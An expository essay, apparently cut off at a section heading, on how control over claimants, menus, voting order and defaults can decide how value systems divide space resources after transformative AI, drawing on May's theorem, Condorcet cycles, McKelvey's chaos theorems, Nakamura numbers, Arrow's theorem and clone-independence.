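# Agenda-Setting Power over Which Value Systems Share in the Long-Term Future

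## Claimants, menus and what a neutral procedure leaves open

Agenda-setting power is the power to shape a collective decision by choosing who takes part, which options they may choose between, the order in which they consider them, and what happens if they fail to agree. Political scientists and economists have studied it mainly in committees, legislatures and elections, but it also bears on the far future. Several writers propose that after transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did), people with different values should divide the resources of space by voting, bargaining or trade. The parties to such a division would be value systems, which are views about what is worth bringing about that a person or group holds or a delegate represents.

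*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a simple case in which most people hold fairly common-sense moral views and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense moral standards, and the utilitarians use all the other reachable galaxies to produce as much wellbeing as they can. Both groups get a future close to the best they could have hoped for, perhaps even if one group is much smaller than the other. This works because one galaxy is enough for the common-sense group, while the utilitarians, who value each additional galaxy about as much as the last, lose almost nothing by giving up one among very many.

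The essay assumes two groups and two plans, which is harmless in an illustration of the gains from trade. In a real negotiation, somebody would have to choose which groups and plans to include, and the result would depend on those choices. Suppose a third group wants distant galaxies left untouched and values each additional untouched galaxy as much as the last. No division could then give both this group and the utilitarians nearly everything they want, since a galaxy cannot both stay untouched and hold as much wellbeing as possible. The essay itself considers mutual gains especially unlikely when the prevailing views value resources in this way. Giving every group nearly everything it wants therefore depends on including only the original two, and a gatekeeper, someone with the power to keep a claimant or an option out, could preserve that result by excluding the third.

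### What a vote or a negotiation needs before it starts

Five things have to be in place: claimants, a menu, an order, a default and a decision rule.

The claimants are the persons, groups or value systems entitled under the procedure to a vote, a seat or a share. An admission rule determines who they are and how many there are. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, might enter as one claimant or as several schools with a vote each. The claimants could vote on how to count hedonists, but only if somebody had already listed who may vote.

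The menu is the set of options open to choice. In the two-group case, the options are ways to divide territory. In the same essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "hybrid good" that combines what two groups value. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, and each side might gain more than it would from half of the resources. A menu of territorial splits excludes that option, no matter how many claimants would like it.

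The order is the sequence in which options come to a vote or parties make offers. The menu and the order together form the agenda. An agenda setter is anyone who chooses the menu, the order of votes or the proposal. Theorems on sequential voting show that order alone can decide a result.

The default, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what happens if no proposal passes or the parties reach no deal. One possible default for distant galaxies is that nobody may use them, and another is that whoever arrives first keeps them. A group with fast ships could hold out for much better terms under the second default.

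The decision rule turns votes or offers into an outcome. It may be majority rule, unanimity, a lottery, or a formula such as the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the default. Forethought points out that even one fixed formula can give very different results at different dates. If Nash bargaining took place now, many people might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once these people are very rich, they would value each further unit of resources as much as the last, so satisfying them would take far more resources.

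The essay acknowledges that procedure matters. It lists majorities banning what minorities value highly among the obstacles to a good outcome, and it notes that any bargain depends on the parties' relative power and on what would happen if talks failed. Its main warning about the list of parties is that when power is concentrated and only a few people have a say, the correct moral view is less likely to be represented. But the list can also be too short, or oddly chosen, when power is widely spread.

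### May's theorem

People often defend a procedure as fair on the ground that it treats all voters and all options alike. For choices between two options this idea has an exact form. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions. Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, restate the theorem with three:

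- Anonymity: the names of the voters do not matter. If the voters exchange ballots among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: the names of the options do not matter. If *a* and *b* change places on every ballot, they change places in the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if *a* wins or ties, and one voter who ranked it last now ranks it first, then *a* becomes the sole winner.

*Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) explains that May himself called the first condition "egalitarian" and also required the rule to be decisive, meaning it always gives a single definite answer (a tie counts as one). Hansen's example of a rule that isn't egalitarian is one that gives a single person a double vote. He also notes that a rule demanding a two-thirds majority is not neutral, because it favours whichever option wins if the other misses the threshold.

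The proof starts with the case where *a* and *b* have equally many supporters. Swapping the names of the two options and then the ballots of the two camps restores the original election, so a rule that ignores the names of options and voters must declare a tie. Now suppose that *n* voters prefer *b* and *n* + *k* prefer *a*, but the rule lets *b* win or tie. If *k* of *a*'s supporters switch to *b*, positive responsiveness makes *b* the sole winner. But the new election is the old one with the names *a* and *b* swapped, so anonymity and neutrality require that *a* win or tie. This contradiction shows that *a* must be the sole winner of the original election, as majority voting prescribes.

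Both symmetry conditions apply to a given list of voters and a given list of options. In Holliday and Pacuit's definitions, anonymity compares elections that have the same options and equally many voters, and neutrality compares elections that have the same voters and equally many options. Neither condition compares an election among three options with an election among two of them, or an electorate that includes some group with one that excludes it. If only landowners may vote, and only between two candidates picked by the largest landowner, a majority vote is as anonymous and neutral, in the technical sense, as one with universal suffrage and open nominations. May asked only how a group should decide once the voters and the two options are settled, so it is not a fault in his theorem that it leaves open how they are settled.

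### Three blocs and one galaxy

With three options, a further difficulty is that majority votes can form a cycle, in which each option loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. He held that the best choice is the option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote, now called the Condorcet winner, but he recognised that a majority cycle may leave no such option (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024, *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*).

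In a hypothetical example, three blocs of equal size must decide what to do with a galaxy. They can fill it with minds in constant bliss (B), leave it as wilderness (W), or open it to settlement by people who live much as people do today (S).

- Hedonists rank B first, then W, then S. They would sooner have an empty galaxy than one with the ordinary amount of suffering.
- Preservationists rank W first, then S, then B, since settlers would leave more of the galaxy alone than a project to convert all of it.
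- Traditionalists rank S first, then B, then W. They want human life to go on as it is, and prefer any kind of life to none.

Hedonists and traditionalists prefer B to W. Hedonists and preservationists prefer W to S. Preservationists and traditionalists prefer S to B. Each majority is two to one, and there is no Condorcet winner. Now suppose a gatekeeper removes one option before the vote.

| Option struck | Remaining vote | Winner | Hedonists get | Preservationists get | Traditionalists get |
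|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | B against W | B | first choice | last choice | second choice |
| B | W against S | W | second choice | first choice | last choice |
| W | S against B | S | last choice | second choice | first choice |

Everyone's preferences are the same in every row, and each row is a majority vote between two options, which meets all of May's conditions. Yet the gatekeeper can produce any of the three outcomes. A bloc that controls the menu can get the option it likes most just by removing the one it likes least.

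Keeping all three options on the menu does not yield a neutral winner either. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, explains why with the same pattern of rankings. Rename B as W, W as S and S as B. The hedonists' ballot becomes the preservationists', theirs becomes the traditionalists', and theirs becomes the hedonists', so the set of ballots is unchanged. A neutral rule that chose B alone would then have to choose W alone from identical ballots. It can therefore only declare a three-way tie, unless something outside the ballots breaks it, such as the lottery, agenda or fixed voter that Feys mentions. Brandt and colleagues compare more than a dozen rules that elect the Condorcet winner when one exists, and every one of them returns all three options on a cycle with equal margins.

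If the tie stands, the default takes effect. A galaxy on which nobody can agree may stay wilderness, which is the outcome the preservationists want. Requiring unanimity would protect any default in the same way, because each of the three options is some bloc's first choice, and that bloc will veto every departure from it if it is the default.

The list of claimants matters as much as the menu. If each claimant has one vote and the hedonists are admitted as two schools with the same ranking, B becomes the only option that never loses. It beats W by three votes to one and draws with S, while W beats S by three to one. If the hedonists have only one vote and the traditionalists are left out, W beats S unanimously and B draws with both. Anonymity holds in both cases because the rule counts every admitted vote equally.

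### How often majorities cycle

Real preferences seldom cycle in elections. Van Deemen (2014) reviewed the evidence in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* and found that scholarly opinion ranged from "very relevant" to "practically irrelevant". Larger collections of data have since favoured the second view. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, turning each respondent's ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking. They found no cycles in 212 parliamentary elections and one in 41 presidential elections (Peru, 2011), which disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups.

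Condorcet winners are also common in ranked-ballot elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found one in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and in all 328 Australian elections in their data. In one of the two American exceptions, a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Only 73.62% of the 22,309 online polls that Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner. Many of those polls had few voters and a long list of options, so ties may account for part of the gap.

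The good record of elections is probably due to voters seeing parties along one or a few lines of conflict. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as left to right, and every voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Majorities cannot cycle when preferences are single-peaked. With three options, this condition requires that the middle one be nobody's last choice. The galaxy example does not meet it, because each option is some bloc's last choice.

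It is doubtful how far this evidence applies to dividing space. Moral views about what to do with a galaxy may differ along many dimensions at once, and Barbaro and Kurella note that a Condorcet winner is then guaranteed only if preferences are symmetric in a way that is highly unlikely in practice. There is no Condorcet winner at all if three blocs divide a stock of galaxies by majority vote and each cares only about the size of its own share. In any split, at least one bloc has a share that the other two can vote to take and divide between themselves, so every split loses to another. Groups that want different things from different places, as in Forethought's case, may avoid this problem, which is a good reason to look for trades before voting.

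Control of the menu still matters when there is no cycle, but it gives the gatekeeper less power. If the preservationists in the example instead rank B second and S last, the options fit on a line with B in the middle, and B beats both W and S by two to one. A gatekeeper who wants wilderness can still get it by removing B, since W beats S, but one who wants settlement cannot get it, because S loses to each of the others.

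## How the order of votes can decide the outcome

A chair who cannot remove any option from the menu may still decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. In the three-bloc example, bliss beats wilderness, wilderness beats settlement and settlement beats bliss. Legislatures often choose among several options by the amendment procedure, in which two options face a majority vote, the winner faces the next option, and so on until one is left. If the blocs vote sincerely, each votes for the option it prefers in each pair, without considering later votes. When bliss faces wilderness first, bliss wins and then loses to settlement. When wilderness faces settlement first, wilderness wins and then loses to bliss. The option that enters last always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost.

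With three options, the chair can make any of them win by choosing the order of votes. When options differ by degrees on several issues at once, the chair can in theory lead sincere voters to almost any outcome.

### From an equal split to 98 per cent

Suppose three claimants, A, B and C, share a stock of galaxies. Each wants as large a share as possible and votes sincerely. They start from an equal split, and A chooses the proposals.

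| Vote | Current shares (A, B, C) | Proposed shares (A, B, C) | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | A, B | C |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.55, 0, 0.45 | A, C | B |
| 3 | 0.55, 0, 0.45 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | A, B | C |

Each proposal wins by two to one, and A ends up with 98 per cent. B supports the last proposal because the second vote left B with nothing, so even 1 per cent is a gain. B and C both prefer the equal split to the final result and would vote to restore it, but A controls the proposals and makes no more. If C controlled them instead, C could use the same steps to get 98 per cent.

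### The chaos theorems

The general result uses a spatial model of voting, in which each dimension is an issue and every possible policy is a point in the space. One dimension might be the fraction of galaxies that stay wild, and another the amount of suffering that settlers may risk. Each voter has an ideal point, and has Euclidean preferences if they always prefer whichever of two policies is nearer to that point. In two dimensions, such a voter finds equally good all policies on any given circle centered on that point.

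In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that when voters have Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other unless some policy is unbeaten. Someone who knows all the voters' preferences and controls the agenda can therefore lead sincere voters from any status quo to any policy, however extreme. Political scientists call results of this kind chaos theorems.

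The idea of the proof is easiest to see with three voters whose ideal points form a triangle. The policies a voter prefers to the current policy, *x*, are those inside a circle centered on the voter's ideal point and passing through *x*. Where two circles overlap, every policy inside the resulting lens beats *x* by two votes to one. Two circles touch without overlapping only if *x* lies on the straight line between their centers. Since *x* cannot lie on all three edges of the triangle, at least one lens always exists, so some policy always beats *x*.

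The setter can also use the chain to move policy outwards. The lens for two voters stretches from *x* to its mirror image across the line through their ideal points. *x* and the centre of the triangle lie on the same side of at least one edge, and the mirror image of *x* across that edge is further from the centre than *x* is. The setter proposes a policy just short of the mirror image, wins, and repeats the move across another edge. The policy swings back and forth, moving further out each time. Once it is far enough out, a majority prefers the setter's real target, which wins the last vote.

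Stability is possible but rare. Charles Plott described the conditions for it in 1967, and Feld, Grofman and Miller state them in terms of median lines in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989). A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. A policy is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. Five voters meet this condition if one is at the centre and the others are to the north, south, east and west. If the northern voter moves slightly east, some median lines miss the centre, and no policy is unbeaten any more.

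The result also holds when voters' indifference curves are not circles. Norman Schofield published a version in 1978 for voters with differentiable utility functions, and Jeffrey Banks later corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey assumed only that voters have continuous utility functions and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, an agenda can generally reach almost any policy, even one that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

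### How far sincere voters will go

The existence of a path does not mean that anybody will take it. Feld and colleagues point out that the setter needs full knowledge of everyone's preferences, voters who will back a proposal they like only slightly better than the status quo, and freedom to hold as many votes and propose as large a change as the plan requires. McKelvey recognised most of these limits, though his theorem still troubled later theorists such as William Riker. In the division example, the last vote depends on B accepting 1 per cent from A, which has just taken away B's half. If B would rather punish A, the plan fails.

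Feld and colleagues use the yolk, the smallest circle that meets every median line, to measure the setter's difficulty. Its centre is roughly the middle of the electorate, and its radius *r* shows how far the voters are from the balance that makes a policy unbeaten. For three voters, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. A policy always beats any other more than 2*r* further from the centre. One vote can therefore move the policy outwards by at most 2*r*, and *k* votes by at most 2*kr*, so getting from the centre to a distance of 20*r* takes at least ten votes. Moving inwards is much easier, because a setter can get from any status quo to any policy nearer the centre in at most two votes.

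Ordinary rules of procedure can further slow movement away from the centre. In an example from Feld and colleagues, no proposal may lie more than 6*r* from the status quo. A setter 10*r* from the centre can then move the outcome at most about 0.6*r* farther out in one vote, and at 30*r* only about 0.2*r*. Anglo-American parliaments normally bring the status quo into the voting last, so a proposal can win only if it beats the status quo directly. Under that rule, A could never move from an equal split to 98 per cent, because B and C would both vote for the equal split in the final vote.

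These limits matter most when the yolk is small compared with the spread of opinion. Feld and colleagues expect this to be the usual case and think the yolk probably shrinks as the number of voters grows. But with three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each ideal point lies only 2*r* from the centre, which is as far as the limit allows policy to move in a single vote. A general election about the use of space might therefore be hard to steer, while a meeting of a few delegates, each casting one vote for a whole value system, could be much easier. Feld and colleagues prove their limits only for Euclidean preferences, which claimants who each want everything for themselves do not have.

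### Voters who look ahead

Sophisticated voters work out where each vote will lead and choose the better final result. If bliss faces wilderness first and the winner faces settlement, every bloc can see that bliss would lose the final vote and wilderness would win it. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between settlement and wilderness. The hedonists vote against bliss, their favourite, because wilderness is their second choice and settlement their last, and so wilderness wins.

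| Opening vote | Enters last | Winner if voters are sincere | Winner if voters are sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss against wilderness | Settlement | Settlement | Wilderness |
| Wilderness against settlement | Bliss | Bliss | Settlement |
| Settlement against bliss | Wilderness | Wilderness | Bliss |

The chair can still get any of the three outcomes, but has to know whether the voters are sincere or sophisticated, because the same order gives a different result for each.

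The three-vote path to 98 per cent also fails if A has to announce it in advance and the other voters look ahead. B can see that accepting 50 per cent now leads to 1 per cent in the end, and that the equal split will beat A's final proposal if it survives until the last vote, since B and C both prefer a third to 1 per cent. B and C therefore vote down every proposal, and the equal split stands.

The general limit on a setter with a fixed agenda depends on a relation called covering. Policy *x* covers policy *y* if *x* beats *y* and everything that beats *x* also beats *y*. The uncovered set contains the policies that no other policy covers. Nicholas Miller suggested in 1980 that sophisticated voting would limit the agenda setter's power. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that a setter who fixes the agenda in advance cannot obtain any policy that the status quo covers. Feld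 and colleagues note that, with Euclidean preferences, the status quo covers every policy more than 4*r* further from the centre than itself, so a fixed agenda cannot lead sophisticated voters to any of those policies, no matter how many votes it contains.

This limit is loose when few parties vote or when they are dividing something. In the three-bloc cycle, no option covers another. In the division example, A can still get 98 per cent from sophisticated voters by announcing two proposals, (0.98, 0, 0.02) and then (0.40, 0.60, 0). If the equal split wins the first vote, A and B will replace it with the second proposal, and C will get nothing. If the first proposal wins, A and C will defend it against the second. C therefore votes with A in the first vote, since 2 per cent is better than nothing.

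C gives in only because A has committed to making its next offer to B. If A could change its mind, C might hold out for a better offer.

### A setter who can adapt

A real chair can often choose the next proposal after seeing the last vote, but cannot commit to it in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models this case. An odd number of voters faces one setter, who makes every proposal but has no vote. In each round, the setter proposes an alternative to the current default, and whichever wins a majority becomes the new default. The number of rounds is finite and known to everyone. The voters and the setter all look ahead, and none of them can commit to future actions.

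In their opening example there are four policies, and the setter ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst. With three voters, the following preferences fit it:

- Voter 1 ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*.
- Voter 2 ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*.
- Voter 3 ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*.

The default is *z*, which all three voters prefer to *w*, but with three rounds the setter still gets *w*. In the last round, she would propose the best policy for her that can beat the default, which is *y* against *z*, *x* against *y*, or *w* against *x*. By the same reasoning, with two rounds left, a default of *z* leads to *x* and a default of *y* leads to *w*. When she proposes *y* at the start, the voters know that keeping *z* will end in *x* and accepting *y* will end in *w*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept. If the setter had to fix her agenda in advance, she could get *x* at best.

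Ali and colleagues call a problem manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer to it. They prove that with a finite menu of *m* policies, strict preferences and at least *m* − 1 rounds, the setter gets her favourite from every starting default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

With Euclidean preferences in three or more dimensions, almost every arrangement of ideal points meets the condition, and with enough rounds the setter can get as close to her ideal as she likes. This holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's ideal is far from all of theirs. The condition fails in one dimension unless the setter's ideal is also the median voter's, and in two dimensions if her ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points span. A setter in that position can gain by adding another issue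 to the package, even one on which the default already matches her ideal.

An agenda setter can manipulate division problems under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. If a proposal needs *q* of *n* votes, the setter can take everything in *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, so three rounds are enough for any quota up to two-thirds. Suppose three claimants hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent under the default, and the setter holds nothing. She takes the 40 per cent in the first round, the 35 per cent in the second and the 25 per cent in the third. The two larger claimants vote for all three proposals because they expect to end up with nothing whatever they do.

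The argument is weakest where it relies on the votes of claimants who expect nothing either way, since they could just as well vote no. Ali and colleagues assume that a voter who is indifferent between two final outcomes always breaks the tie the same way. They also describe an equilibrium without this assumption, in which indifferent voters support the setter only in the last two rounds. In the example, the setter then stops at 75 per cent, and the smallest claimant keeps its 25 per cent.

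The setter also needs a deadline. When talks can go on indefinitely, voters know that any policy they accept may be amended again, so they are more careful about what they accept. In the four-policy example, the setter then gets no further than *y*. More generally, with strict preferences and a finite menu, she does no better in open-ended talks than with a single proposal. Ali and colleagues conclude that a setter may benefit from inventing a crisis to create a deadline. The division of space has no natural deadline unless the first launches create one. Claimants who distrust the chair therefore have a reason to keep the terms open to revision, and the chair has a reason to insist on a signing date. Voters might also protect themselves by forming blocs that the setter cannot play off against each other, but Ali and colleagues leave open how well this would work.

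### Shorter menus and larger majorities

Much of this power comes from majority cycles, so one remedy is a procedure in which cycles cannot occur. In 1979, the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura proved how short the menu must be to rule them out. A coalition is winning if its members have enough votes to pass a proposal. The Nakamura number of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. If the menu has fewer options than this number, at least one option is always unbeaten. Otherwise, some pattern of preferences leaves every option beaten.

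A cycle of *k* options needs *k* winning coalitions, each preferring one option to the next around the cycle. If one person belonged to all of them, that person's preferences would form a cycle too, which no consistent ranking allows. Under majority rule, any two winning coalitions share a member, but three may not. The smallest number of winning coalitions with no common member is therefore three, so only menus of two options are sure to avoid a cycle. The exception is a group of exactly four voters, where the number is four and menus of three options are also safe.

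A higher quota raises the number. For nine delegates, the figures are as follows.

| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Nakamura number | Longest safe menu | Delegates needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 options | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 options | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 options | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 options | 2 |
| 9 | Infinite | Any length | 1 |

Cutting the menu to two options prevents cycles, but in the three-bloc example, whoever chooses the two can pick the winner. A higher quota allows a longer menu without cycles, but it also lets a small minority keep the default in place. If a change needs eight of nine votes, any two delegates who prefer the default can block it.

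A high quota also gives little protection against a setter who proposes in real time. Ali and colleagues prove that a certain number of rounds is enough for a setter to take everything in a division problem, and they note that this number equals the Nakamura number of the quota rule. Raising the requirement from six votes to eight only means she may need nine rounds instead of three. Requiring unanimity does stop her, because it gives every claimant a veto.

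### Votes on linked principles

Negotiators may prefer to settle principles one at a time before turning to whole plans. Order matters too if the principles are logically linked. Suppose three delegates vote on whether to prevent severe suffering wherever possible, whether wild animals can suffer severely, and whether to ban the seeding of planets with wildlife. All three agree that the ban should pass if and only if both of the other propositions do.

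| Delegate | Prevent severe suffering | Animals can suffer severely | Ban seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent. If the delegates vote on suffering and animals first, they accept both and the ban follows. If they vote on the ban first, they reject it, and must then reject whichever of the other two propositions comes last. By choosing the order, a chair can get either answer to any one of the three questions.

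*The Condorcet set* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2014) gives a general account of such votes. A consistent set of answers belongs to the Condorcet set if no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same propositions and at least one more. Suppose propositions are voted on one at a time, and the majority decides each one unless earlier decisions have already settled it. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe prove that the results this procedure can produce, across all possible orders, are exactly the members of the Condorcet set. The more members the set has, the more outcomes a chair can bring about through order alone. If the majority's answers are consistent, the set has one member and order makes no difference. Otherwise, it has at least three. Order can never matter if every logical link between the propositions is a simple implication from one answer to another.

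How much the order of votes matters depends on what the propositions are about. When delegates rank options by voting on pairs, a single majority preference that is inconsistent with the others can be enough to let the chair decide any comparison through the order of votes, much as in the chaos theorems. The chair usually has less power over budgets. Suppose three delegates vote on how to divide 100 galaxies among wilderness, settlement and research, and they prefer the allocations (50, 40, 10), (50, 30, 20) and (40, 40, 20). The median amounts are 50, 40 and 20, which add up to 110. Nehring and colleagues show that each use then gets at most its median and at least 10 less than its median, so the chair can decide only which uses bear the shortfall.

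The range is far wider if the three delegates are claimants who each want all 100 galaxies for themselves. Two of the three then oppose giving any claimant even one galaxy, so the median preferred share for each claimant is zero and any division is possible. If the chair puts the shares of B and C to the vote first, majorities reject giving either of them anything. A then receives all 100 galaxies, because every galaxy must be allocated.

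## How adding or removing options changes the winner

When voters rank every option on a single ballot, the chair has no sequence of votes to arrange, but the choice of options can still decide the result. For example, five delegates must choose between leaving a galaxy wild (A) and settling it (B). Three prefer A and two prefer B. Under the Borda count, an option earns one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so A wins by three points to two. The chair then adds C, a settlement plan much like B but slightly worse. All five delegates rank C immediately below B, and B now wins with seven points to A's six.

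| Delegates | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody ranks C first. All five delegates give B an extra point for being above C, but only three give one to A.

Suppose every delegate ranks the versions of each plan next to each other and in the same order. The best version of A then beats the best version of B only when the number of A's supporters times the number of versions of A is greater than the number of B's supporters times the number of versions of B. If B has only one version, one delegate in a hundred can therefore make A win by adding 99 inferior copies of it.

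A's supporters have two defences. They can rank C above B, which restores A's lead but requires them to misreport their preferences. They can also add an inferior copy of A, after which A beats B by 11 points to 9. The second defence works only if they can also nominate options, so a chair who controls nominations can block it.

### Arrow's theorem and the menu

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings satisfies a short list of apparently modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states five:

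- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every person compares *x* and *y* in the same way in two sets of rankings, the group ranking also compares *x* and *y* in the same way in both.

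With more than two options and a finite number of people, no procedure satisfies all five.

The independence condition concerns changes in people's preferences while the menu stays fixed. Arrow blurred this point by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the poll, which changes the menu but not the preferences. Still, the condition is connected to menu changes. If a procedure looks only at rankings of the options on the menu, and never reverses its comparison of *x* and *y* when other options are added or removed, it must compare them on a long menu as it would if they were the only two options. Only people's preferences between *x* and *y* can then affect the comparison, which is what Arrow's independence condition requires. Any procedure that uses only these rankings and meets the other four conditions must therefore sometimes change its comparison of two options when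 a third is added or removed.

Arrow's theorem is about whole rankings, and a change lower in a ranking need not affect the winner. The three-bloc cycle proves directly that deleting a losing option can change the winner under any rule that settles two-option contests by majority. Whichever option the rule picks from the full menu, the gatekeeper can delete one of the others so that the winner faces only an option that beats it by two to one.

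When a Condorcet winner exists and the rule always elects it, the gatekeeper can change the result only by removing that winner or adding an option that at least ties with it. Real electorates usually have a Condorcet winner, so how much the menu matters depends heavily on the rule. In the five-delegate example, A is the Condorcet winner both before and after C enters, and only the Borda count lets C defeat it.

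Some critics think Arrow's independence condition is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports political scientist Gerry Mackie's argument that in the 2000 American presidential election, preferences about Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to whether voters wanted Al Gore or George W. Bush, but preferences about Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, may not have been. A voter who places several serious options between Gore and Bush may care more about the difference between them than one who ranks them next to each other. This is the best case for counting positions, as Borda did, but it depends on the options on the ballot being a fair sample of the possibilities. In the five-delegate example, the gap that C creates between B and A on two ballots reflects only the chair's decision to nominate C.

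Another response is to collect grades instead of rankings. If each person grades every option from "excellent" to "terrible" and the group orders options by their median grade, an option's standing depends only on its own grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea in 2007, and Arrow accepted late in life that his framework had unnecessarily excluded it. It works if people grade against a fixed common standard. If a hedonist calls a plan "good" because the only other plan on the list is dreadful, they will grade it differently on a better list, so adding or removing options can again affect the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

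### Clones

Two options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. The economist Nicolaus Tideman gave the standard definition, and his paper opens with an election for class treasurer when he was 12. He was running against a girl named Michelle, and he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, a clone of an option takes votes from it. Under the Borda count, a clone that everyone ranks just below the original raises the original's score. A chair can therefore try to defeat an option under plurality by nominating a similar rival, or help an option under Borda by nominating a similar but worse one.

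Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, defines a set of clones as two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between any two or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if deleting a clone changes neither whether a member of its set wins nor whether any given outsider wins. Plurality and Borda both fail this test. The alternative vote passes, apart from complications over ties. Under that rule, voters rank the candidates, and the count repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate. When one clone is eliminated, its ballots go to another clone, so their supporters lose nothing when several clones run.

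Clones are easier to produce when the options are texts or plans than when they are people. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that anyone voting on drafts of an organisation's guiding principles can introduce a near-duplicate of an existing draft. Someone could just as easily copy a charter for the use of distant galaxies and alter a clause. Clones can also matter outside ordinary elections, for instance when a Borda count combines moral theories' rankings of the options or when one party to a bargain splits into two.

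### Control by the chair and withdrawal by candidates

Adding clones is one way to interfere with an election by changing the set of candidates. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied election control, in which a chair who knows every ballot adds or deletes candidates to make a favourite win, while the voters still vote sincerely. They asked how much computation the chair would need.

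If only a Condorcet winner can be elected, adding candidates never helps the chair's favourite, because a favourite that is not already the Condorcet winner fails to beat some existing candidate, and new candidates cannot change that. The chair can easily make the favourite win by deleting every candidate it does not beat. Under plurality, either adding or deleting candidates can succeed, but finding the right ones is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection when there are few options, since a chair with ten spare plans has only 1,024 combinations to check. According to Berker and colleagues, later work found that choosing clones to change a result is computationally easy under many common rules.

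Candidates can also change the set of options by withdrawing. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton called a voting rule candidate stable if no candidate can gain by withdrawing when all the others run. In their model, each candidate ranks the possible winners and puts itself first. In 2001 they showed that with three or more candidates, every rule that elects a unanimous favourite and is not a dictatorship gives some candidate a reason to withdraw under some set of preferences. In the five-delegate election, for example, C can't win, but its presence changes the winner from A to B. If C's sponsor prefers A to B, the sponsor does better by withdrawing C.

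The result allows candidates to have any preferences about their rivals. Berker and colleagues consider a narrower case, in which each candidate would rather see a close clone win than a distant one. Under a rule that is independent of clones, every candidate then does at least as well by running as by staying out, whatever the others do. So a bloc whose members agree on what they want could safely propose several versions of its plan. Blocs whose preferences don't fit this pattern, such as hedonists who favour wilderness only when settlement is the alternative, would still have reasons to withhold a plan.

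### Rules that resist clones

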